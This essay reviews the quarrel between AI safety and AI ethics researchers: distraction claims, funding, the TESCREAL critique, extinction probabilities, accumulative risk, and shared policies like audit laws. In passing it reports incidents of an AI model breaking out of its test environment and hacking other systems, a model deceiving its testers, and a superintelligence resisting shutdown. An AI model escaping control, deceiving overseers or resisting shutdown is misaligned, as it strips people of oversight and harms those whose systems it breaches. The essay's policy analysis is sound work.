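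That drop is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it is weak. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. When they repeated the question with 4,800 new participants, the rating went up by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People also considered present-day harms more likely than catastrophe.

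*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". There was some reason to trust Hoes, who had called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper and clearly had no wish to help AI safety. But in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

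A participant could give both kinds of harm the highest rating, but a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

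### Laws, money and researchers' time

Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians had done. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He worried it would burden the state's AI companies and objected that it ignored smaller, specialised systems. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss.

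These examples show that lawmakers did not forget present-day harms, but not what Newsom or Biden would have signed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also admit that some measures compete. A developer worried about current models might spend money on removing bias and toxic language from the training data, which might do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

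Politicians have also worried about distraction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not keep policymakers from dealing with cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. Its warning is a reason to watch for distraction, but it doesn't show that any has occurred.

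Money is harder to trace. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, point out that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety. Much of that money would probably not have gone to AI ethics otherwise. The funder also supports global health, so the money is more likely to have been diverted from causes such as malaria nets. The distraction argument is stronger for government money, because officials with a fixed budget for AI have to choose. In 2023 the UK gave £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models, but only the budget discussions could show whether any of it would otherwise have paid for work on biased or abusive systems.

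Nobody has measured the effect on researchers' time either. The number of safety papers at major conferences grew sharply between 2020 and 2025, but the new authors may have come from ordinary machine learning rather than AI ethics. A good test would track what people who published on fairness before 2023 worked on afterwards.

The distraction argument is therefore wrong about what ordinary readers care about, at least in the short run. Whether it is right about budgets and careers is still an open question, and AI safety researchers who cite Hoes and Gilardi against that claim are citing evidence about readers' concerns instead.

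### Whether extinction talk serves the companies

Suppose an AI company solves alignment, so that its model does exactly what the company wants. The model would still help an employer monitor warehouse workers by the second, or a government track its critics. AI ethics researchers have this problem in mind when they complain that AI safety researchers treat a question of power as an engineering problem.

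In Science in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Their article, *AI safety on whose terms?*, argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that build, buy and live with it. They also noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that engineers who work on safety in other fields have long thought this way.

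Loi and colleagues explain why a company might prefer to discuss extinction. The company's profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits don't matter. Either way, worrying about extinction costs the company nothing this year, whereas a rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots could cost it a great deal. The company can look responsible by funding alignment research and avoid answering for what its products do now.

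This works only while the warning stays as vague as the one-sentence statement of 2023. People who take extinction seriously are now asking for a pause on training and for a ban enforced with prison sentences, and either would hurt an AI company far more than most rules about bias.

The companies' behaviour fits that distinction. The executives and investors behind Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, which they would hardly have done if laws about catastrophe were good for business. Swoboda and colleagues note that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to think about dangerous AI would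 not have needed such agreements.

Companies can also benefit from dismissing the risk of extinction. Among the critics quoted by Swoboda and colleagues is Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta was releasing powerful models that anyone could download, so rules against future dangers threatened it directly. If a company's interest in a view were enough to discredit it, Clegg's support would discredit the distraction argument.

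Loi and colleagues also object that people who warn about superintelligence treat it as inevitable, which leaves only the question of how to align it and keeps citizens from asking whether they want it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the prevailing story about AI makes its current course look unavoidable. This is a good criticism of executives who announce that AGI is nearly here, and perhaps of some alignment researchers. It does not apply to people who want a ban, since they must believe that governments can stop superintelligence. Yet Loi and colleagues cite an article by Yudkowsky with "We Need to Shut it All Down" in its title as an example of pessimistic determinism.

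### The argument from ideology

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued that a "TESCREAL bundle" of beliefs drives the race to build AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon.

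DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces Gebru and Torres's paper, traces the push for AGI to the British and American eugenics movements of the twentieth century. It holds that the movement to build AGI still contains much of the racism, ableism and sexism of eugenics, and uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. Summarising the evidence in a piece also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) writes that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and that the later movements grew out of it or share members with it. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven movements promise paradise and warn of apocalypse, and that sometimes the same machine could bring either. Wealthy supporters have given the movements tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres also quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, whom Jaiswal describes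 as known for scientific racism.

Part of this history is undisputed. Yudkowsky started out on the Extropians' mailing list, and the rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap. The quotations are weaker evidence because they show that some prominent people said ugly things, but not how many researchers agree with them. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI holds these beliefs.

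Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, replied in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

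The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* argues that judging an idea by its ancestry is like calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. The objection is correct about whether the warnings are true, since what Yudkowsky read as a teenager has no bearing on whether an AI can escape human control. But Gebru and Torres are also asking whom the public should trust to decide what a good future looks like, and what a movement's leaders have said about race and intelligence is relevant to that question.

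Their paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. The maker of a heart monitor can list what the device must do and test each item. Nobody can write such a list for a system that is supposed to do anything, so Gebru and Torres consider such systems inherently unsafe and want developers to build ones with a clear, limited purpose. Many people in AI safety would agree that nobody knows how to test a general system properly. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

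Posts from the rationalist side seldom take up that argument. *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community* complains that critics of TESCREAL analyse the community as a social group and don't seem interested in the arguments about AI itself. That complaint is fair for much of the exchange on Twitter, but not for what Gebru and Torres wrote about testing.

### Whether extinction risk is speculative

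A widely cited 2022 AI ethics paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues drew attention to how often AI systems don't work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite it for the argument that fears of losing control assume abilities that systems in use often lack. If a city's facial recognition software can't tell two faces apart, the city has no reason to fear losing control of it. Vendors' claims about their systems were unreliable, and anyone who repeated those claims as warnings was helping the vendors.

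*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically re-examines *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the forecast *AI 2027*. It describes their case as a chain of claims in which an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence, which turns out to be misaligned and lethal. The events of 2026 are more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

Events this year have refuted the argument that AI is too incompetent to escape control. A system that barely works could not have broken out and hacked others, as the OpenAI model did in the Hugging Face incident, or breached government systems. Frequent failure is not much protection either, because an agent that fails at nineteen break-ins can still succeed at the twentieth.

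The incidents are much weaker evidence for the other steps in the argument. They do not show that an AI wants to survive, that its improvement will escape human control, or that people would be unable to switch off a system that had escaped. The companies could still find out what had happened and tell the public. An AI ethics researcher could reasonably treat the same events as present-day harm and ask who at OpenAI is responsible for the damage.

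Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own methods show, on a smaller scale, how far AI has come and that people still can't take its results for granted. They used one model to score papers and another to sort the arguments of 163 papers into 94 categories and 15 themes. A few years ago, this sorting would have taken research assistants months. But the two researchers didn't have time to check the themes independently.

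Critics also dispute the probabilities given for AI extinction. Loi and colleagues contrast it with a coin toss. Anyone can establish a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but AI extinction has never happened, so experts can only offer personal judgements. A median estimate of 5% from a survey of machine learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as often cited, is not based on any observed frequency. That is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement in calculations, but it doesn't justify using zero instead, since that would also be a personal judgement.

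Other sceptics believe that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asking in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. They reply that this underestimates a superintelligence, which could manipulate people and would expect them to try to shut it down. Their reply depends on defining superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, including avoiding shutdown. It doesn't show that anyone will build such a system, or that it would arrive before people had seen weaker ones misbehave. People do have chances to act before then, and the 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use one of them.

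Specialists do not agree on one main danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Worries from both the safety and ethics communities are therefore near the top of the list.

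### Complaints from AI safety

People in AI safety tend to treat today's systems as an early stage, while many AI ethics researchers study how the systems in use now affect people. To the first group, the second can seem to be fixing small problems while a much larger one approaches. The complaint has some basis. Gebru and her co-authors called powerful digital minds hypothetical in 2023, and Semafor's technology editor wrote in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) that AI so far amounted to "automation tools". Both descriptions look dated now that AI agents break into other companies' computers.

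But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that calling AI ethics researchers "AI capability deniers" is one of the stereotypes that grow when the two fields don't talk. AlgorithmWatch, for example, says it takes long-term risks from powerful systems seriously. AI ethics researchers can also argue that stronger AI makes their questions more urgent, because a more capable system gives the company that has it more power over everyone else.

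They also have good reason to distrust forecasts from people selling the product. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman's announcement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, possibly in 2025. It is hard to say whether he was right, because people mean such different things by "AGI". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the label creates an illusion of consensus and makes it harder to choose good research goals. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, also co-wrote this paper. Forecasts about particular abilities, such as breaking out of a test environment, are much easier to check.

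Another complaint is that the remedies AI ethics proposes are too vague to build. An engineer can reduce how often a model obeys dangerous requests, but "justice" and "participation" have no ready measure. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, only the ethics papers discuss participatory methods and equitable decision-making, so safety researchers may well find these ideas unfamiliar.

The criticism is unfair to much of the field. AI ethics researchers produced model cards and methods for detecting bias, and AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for assessing how a system affects fundamental rights. Limiting a system's purpose is an engineering requirement, even if companies dislike it. Other remedies are hard to build because they aren't software. For example, a right to appeal against an automated refusal needs a law and an office with staff to handle appeals. AI safety researchers also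 have no finished remedy for their central problem, since nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

AI ethics researchers also doubt that "human values" can be reduced to a target. Of the 32 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as confrontational, 12 deal with how to model what people want and teach it to AI systems, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. In some of the confrontational papers, researchers question whether anyone can combine different people's conflicting values into a single goal. A safety researcher who calls AI ethics impractical has to answer that objection too, because a precise method is not much use if it reaches the wrong goal.

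Some people in AI safety suspect that AI ethics researchers are trying to undermine their work. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most researchers on AI bias had been "very scornful" of extinction risk, and guessed that they were stretching the word "safety" to shut down efforts to prevent extinction. He wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Nelson replied that the word had always covered a wide range of harms, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports the broad meaning and argues that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits.

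Yudkowsky had a practical point. The American AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, and one attendee at a meeting of White House advisers worried that conservatives would come to see all of it as "woke AI". But Yudkowsky's accusation of sabotage was a guess, and it closely resembles Gebru's charge that investors use talk of extinction as a diversion. Both treat the other side's stated concern as a cover for something else, and neither offers much evidence of what people on that side believe.

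### Whether scale should set priorities

AI safety researchers' most basic complaint about AI ethics concerns the number of lives at stake. If AI could kill everyone, then even a small reduction in the probability might do more good than ending a harm that affects thousands. Suppose one research programme lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, while another will certainly save 50,000 people from deaths that faulty medical software would have caused. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the first programme saves 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than the second. But if survival would also allow a trillion people to live in the future, the first programme saves a further million lives on average, far more than the second.

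Loi and colleagues object to nearly every part of this calculation. They say that the one in a million and the trillion are both guesses, that multiplying them produces a figure large enough to outweigh any present concern, and that the result looks neutral because everybody dislikes extinction. They also reject treating a violation of one person's rights as a quantity that benefits to others can outweigh. They think the two communities can't have a real dialogue while one of them uses a method that always overrides the other's priorities.

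Loi and colleagues add that such calculations may favour dangers with a short, simple path to catastrophe. In a longer path, violations of human rights could weaken democracy, a weak democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and without cooperation humanity might be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as misaligned AI and complain that longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that it would take research to show that this bias exists.

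Brennan answers that most people who fear AI don't need a trillion future lives to justify their concern. They expect very powerful systems within decades and think the danger is considerable, so they are worried about themselves and their children. If the programme in the example lowered the risk by one in a thousand, it would save 8 million living people on average. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That is true for someone who thinks extinction fairly likely, but for someone who puts the chance at one in a million, the decision depends almost entirely on how much future people count and whether rights can be traded.

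Loi and colleagues describe the theory accurately, but effective altruist funders don't follow its arithmetic strictly. Brennan writes that they spread their money over several causes, including ones that help people now, partly because the best opportunities in any single area run out.

### Disputes about facts, values and power

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to separate disagreements about evidence from conflicts of values, and technical negotiation from political struggle. Most of the quarrels above mix these, but they can be pulled apart:

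| Dispute | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do extinction warnings take money and laws from present-day harms? | Fact | Budgets, bills and careers, compared over time |
| Can AI systems escape human control? | Fact | Controlled tests and full reports of incidents |
| Do AI ethics researchers underrate progress? | Fact | Dated forecasts from both communities |
| How much should a tiny chance of extinction count against certain harm now? | Value | No evidence, though argument can change minds |
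| May a benefit to many outweigh one person's rights? | Value | No evidence |
| Who decides what AI companies may build, and who pays for the damage? | Power | Laws, courts, elections and bargaining |

Even the factual disputes differ in how far evidence can settle them. Researchers could find out within a year or two whether scholars have left fairness research for AI safety. Tests can show that a system resists shutdown in a laboratory, but no test short of disaster can prove that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a long run of safe systems would not prove that the next one is safe.

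The charge that talk of extinction serves AI companies raises questions of both fact and power. Researchers can check which rules each company has supported or fought. But even if they found that executives were sincere in their warnings, they would still have to decide whether those executives should have a large say in the rules.

Settling the facts would still resolve much of the quarrel. If both communities thought extinction within thirty years was reasonably likely, few AI ethics researchers would need longtermism to care about it. If both thought it was practically impossible, most people in AI safety would have little reason to rank it above discrimination. The value conflict matters most when the probability is small and people disagree about how small it is.

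Money may keep the distrust going whatever the evidence shows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some funding sources encourage confrontation. They suspect that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of the confrontation, but did not study these causes. If a foundation or ministry has one budget for AI, a researcher applying to it has a reason to argue that the other community's problem is exaggerated. Comparing successful and unsuccessful grant applications from both fields would show whether applicants do this and whether funders reward them for it.

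## Methods of building cooperation between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety and AI ethics researchers can work together without first settling their disputes. They can share a research problem, agree on how present-day harms might grow into a catastrophe, support the same policy for different reasons, write up their disagreements jointly, or join the same organisations and sign the same statements. Agreeing on how harms might grow requires the most of them, while supporting the same policy requires the least, because nobody has to change their mind about anything else.

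Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, in which the two fields cooperate on chosen problems and state their remaining disagreements openly. They argue only for bridging research problems, and leave it to anthropologists and sociologists to find out whether the communities can or should grow closer. Kasirzadeh also developed a theory that links present-day harms to existential risk. She works at both Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, so two of the main proposals for bridging come from someone who works partly for an AI company.

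### Shared research problems

A joint project needs a question that researchers in both fields already care about, and people who know enough about both fields to notice when one field's answer creates a problem for the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: opaque models, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, failure in unfamiliar conditions, and malicious use.

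Researchers in the two fields often ask different questions about the same risk. When a model is opaque, AI ethics researchers tend to want an explanation that a rejected applicant can act on, while AI safety researchers want to find the computation inside the model so that they can monitor or change it. Sometimes one experiment could serve both. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic model that a company trained on patients in another country. A safety researcher would measure how far its accuracy drops, and an ethics researcher would ask whether it drops further for some groups of patients. Both could use the same test data if it includes each patient's group.

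The fields meet most directly in work on value alignment. In reward modelling, for example, developers train one AI model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its predictions to train another. A bridging paper might use this safety method to study an ethics question, such as whose preferences the model should learn. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each. Confrontational papers also concentrate on these subjects.

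None of the 59 bridging papers addresses robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change or somebody attacks it. A fifth of the disengaged papers do, and at that rate about 12 bridging papers would too. The method exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper at most three narrow topics based on its title and abstract, so a robustness test deep inside a paper would not count. Still, bridging papers mostly discuss which values AI should serve and who should govern it, and seldom discuss the engineering.

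Methods for reducing toxic speech in language models have biased the models against marginalised groups, as Weidinger and colleagues noted in a paper that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote. For instance, a filter that blocks every message containing a slur will also block people describing the abuse they have received. The developers' measure of toxicity would improve even though the filter blocked people they meant to protect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore want systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact, and of who is harmed when they conflict.

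They identify four other opportunities, the largest of which is a joint account of what tests of AI systems can prove. About three quarters of the papers outside the disengaged group discuss this subject. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Both are problems of validity, and the two fields could write one set of standards to address them.

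Safety and ethics researchers could also work together on models that anyone can download. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, while ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think technical research on open models has to address both concerns. They also want more research on groups of AI systems, which only six of the papers discuss. If a thousand companies build agents from the same components, each agent could pass its own safety test and they could still all fail at the same time.

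The last opportunity is public oversight of the race between AI companies. Of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, 13 discuss giving overseers knowledge and enforceable authority, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics does. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss it, so ethics researchers who write about oversight seem more likely to do so while arguing with AI safety than while cooperating with it.

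These opportunities are gaps in the literature that a language model helped to find, and they are not evidence that joint projects would do better than separate ones. Joint projects can also fail when teams divide the work without checking how the parts affect each other. If the safety team handles attacks and the ethics team handles fairness without this check, the toxicity filter will go wrong as it did before.

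### A common account of harm

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about AI differed from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this separation is unsound. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

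Kasirzadeh compares the second hypothesis to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. If she is right, some of the harms that AI ethics researchers study are early stages of the catastrophe that AI safety researchers fear. To accept this, people in AI safety would have to believe that a catastrophe could happen without superintelligence, and people in AI ethics would have to believe that the harms they study could cause civilisation to collapse.

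Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. One chain of events in it runs like this:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda spread until people cannot tell which messages are genuine.
2. People stop trusting the news and their governments.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
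4. Financial markets, which AI has already made unstable, collapse, and riots break out.
5. Distrust prevents governments from restoring order or cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilisation never recovers.

Some of these steps have small precedents. Deepfakes are common, and AI agents have already breached government systems. It is less certain that deepfakes would lead to general distrust, because people lose faith in governments for many other reasons. Distrust also might not stop a country from repairing its power stations, since engineers do not need the public to believe the news to restart a turbine.

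The last step of Kasirzadeh's argument is the weakest. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future, she replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can spread, but not that the damage is permanent, since schools and borders reopened. Countries also use their connections to send help, including spare parts, food and vaccines.

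*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) accounts for recovery by calculating the chance that a catastrophe occurs and leads to an existential outcome as *p* × (1 − *Q*), where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance that humanity then avoids that outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack on the grids and, because trust has eroded, a 25% chance that such an attack grows into a global catastrophe. Then *p* is 5%. If *Q* is 95%, the existential risk from this route is 0.25%.

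Now suppose that better protection against deepfakes keeps trust high, and that only 5% of such attacks would grow into a global catastrophe. The existential risk falls to 0.05%, a fifth of what it was. These numbers are invented, but they show how work on a present-day harm could count as preventing existential risk. The result also depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If humanity would recover 999 times out of 1,000, the original risk would be only 0.005%, and the danger of permanent collapse would add little to the ordinary reasons for fighting deepfakes.

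The formula covers only routes that pass through a catastrophe, but people might also lose control permanently without one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, takes up Kasirzadeh's hypothesis alongside older ideas of slow decline, and describes AI replacing people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. This gives a better reason to expect a permanent loss of control than a blackout does, because people would have to recover through institutions that no longer depend on them.

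*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns part of that scenario into a flowchart, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Customers want capable AI, so regulators would find it hard to reduce the danger at its source. Most of the protection would have to come later, from regulating how employers use AI and supporting people who lose their income. Researchers who already study labour conditions would be more useful for this work than specialists in reward hacking.

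Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that feedback in their scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real people strike, vote, pass laws and refuse to use products. The Hollywood strikes and this year's campaigns against data centres fit his criticism. He slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh's paper, which mentions temporary recoveries and says that corrective feedback can contain a crisis until it reaches a threshold. But such feedback plays no real part in her scenario, where governments respond to citizens' resistance to surveillance by increasing it.

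Resistance might not make the world safer. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a rupture caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the technology arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers believe a sound bank will fail, withdraw their money, and make it fail. A society that expects AI to take every job could fall into serious conflict while most people are still employed.

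Other researchers have adopted Kasirzadeh's vocabulary, though not always to unite the fields. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harms that build up through everyday AI use and argues that they deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". This again separates accumulative risks from existential ones, the division Kasirzadeh wanted to remove.

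Her policy proposal is easier for both sides to support. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of regulators who watch different sectors and exchange data, as financial regulators do. A government could adopt both without deciding which hypothesis is more likely.

A shared account of harm can also distort priorities. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk could become existential. If funders judged present-day harms by their contribution to a possible collapse, they would support work on deepfakes and neglect the wrongful arrest of one man in Detroit. Many AI ethics researchers would see this as the same ranking by scale that AI safety already uses.

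### Agreement on a policy for different reasons

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI two years before the public quarrel over the pause letter. They recommend such agreements when a theoretical disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

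Stix and Maas draw on the history of other technologies. In the early 2000s, a public dispute between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the field to a caricature, and its members missed a chance to influence policy together. By contrast, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped to prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases suggest that unity helps, but so few examples cannot show how much it contributed to either result.

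People and groups with near-term and long-term concerns about AI, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together for years on rules for its military uses. Stix and Maas also propose joint work on disinformation, on publishing research that others could misuse, and on protecting citizens from covert manipulation. Someone worried about surveillance can support protection from manipulation to safeguard people's privacy now, and a longtermist can support it because a future government might use tools for manipulation to make its values permanent.

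A law on independent audits and incident reporting is a good test of the idea, because both communities have asked for something like it:

| Part of the law | Reasons from AI safety | Reasons from AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors examine AI systems | Developers may miss or hide dangerous abilities | Developers may miss or hide discrimination and misuse of data |
| Companies report serious incidents | A small escape may warn of a larger loss of control | People cannot seek redress for harm they never hear about |
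| A regulator can enforce the findings | Competition tempts companies to skip precautions | Companies have far more power than the people they harm |

Supporters from the two communities could campaign for this law together until they had to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Both would include the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked others. AI ethics researchers would also include a wrongful arrest after a mistaken facial recognition match, which a law covering only the most powerful models would leave out. AI safety researchers would include a model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory, but because nobody was hurt, it would fall outside a law that defined an incident as an injury or a violation of rights.

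A broad definition could cover all three cases, but the regulator would then need enough staff to handle reports from every police force and employer as well as the AI laboratories. If the budget ran short, each community would want its own cases handled first.

Their demands also differ on timing and secrecy. AI safety researchers want auditors present while a company trains a model, because an unsafe model might cause damage before its release. AI ethics researchers want auditors to return after release, since much of the harm depends on who uses a system and on whom. They would generally want the findings published so that the people affected can use them, while safety researchers would want to withhold details that explain how to build a weapon. A public summary with a confidential annex might satisfy both groups.

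The two sides would probably find it hardest to agree on what should happen after a failed audit. Many extinction-risk advocates would want the regulator to stop training, while AI ethics researchers might accept continued training if the company withdrew the harmful product and compensated its victims. The campaign could leave this question to a later law, but Stix and Maas warn that leaving such questions open makes an agreement brittle. The partners may not discover where they disagree until they have to make a decision.

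Stix and Maas describe two other weaknesses. An early agreement can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy, and a careless one may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. The civil society groups in Charbel's account made the second mistake when they submitted a joint text that named no risks. Stix and Maas advise partners to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

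### Structured disagreement

Opponents can also cooperate by working out together exactly where they disagree. Two groups with very different expectations of AI did this in 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

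That July, people from both groups attended a two-day workshop and looked for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a joint article, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published the article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025 with 11 points of agreement.

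In their joint article, Kapoor and Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team reached some of their agreements by defining "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do nearly everything people do faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team accepts that AI will be a fairly normal technology until such systems exist. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if such systems arrived within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether that will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan do not believe that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because a system would need experience of the real world, which takes time. The three members of the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI that, at the time, fell between 2030 and 2035.

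The two groups also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and governments should protect whistleblowers. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems, and they want governments to watch for an "intelligence explosion" in which a company's AI rapidly improves itself without outsiders knowing. An audit law could therefore win support from people who completely disagree about superintelligence.

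Opponents can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. In the article, the two groups predict that AI systems will still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This seems too cautious, because AI was already solving famous open problems in mathematics by autumn 2026. Their prediction that AI would soon match experts on most existing benchmarks has held up much better.

The article did not reconcile the two groups' world views either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find and why people committed to one world view struggle to understand another. A year after the joint article, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and criticised people on both sides of their own position.

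Kapoor and colleagues group opinions on AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. AI executives often take the first seriously but not the second. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because these critics also expect superintelligence to overwhelm every institution and so concentrate on slowing it down. A contrasting group defends existing professions and rules as if they should never change. Supporters of STABL take both the power and the obstacles seriously. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they treat alignment as one defence among many.

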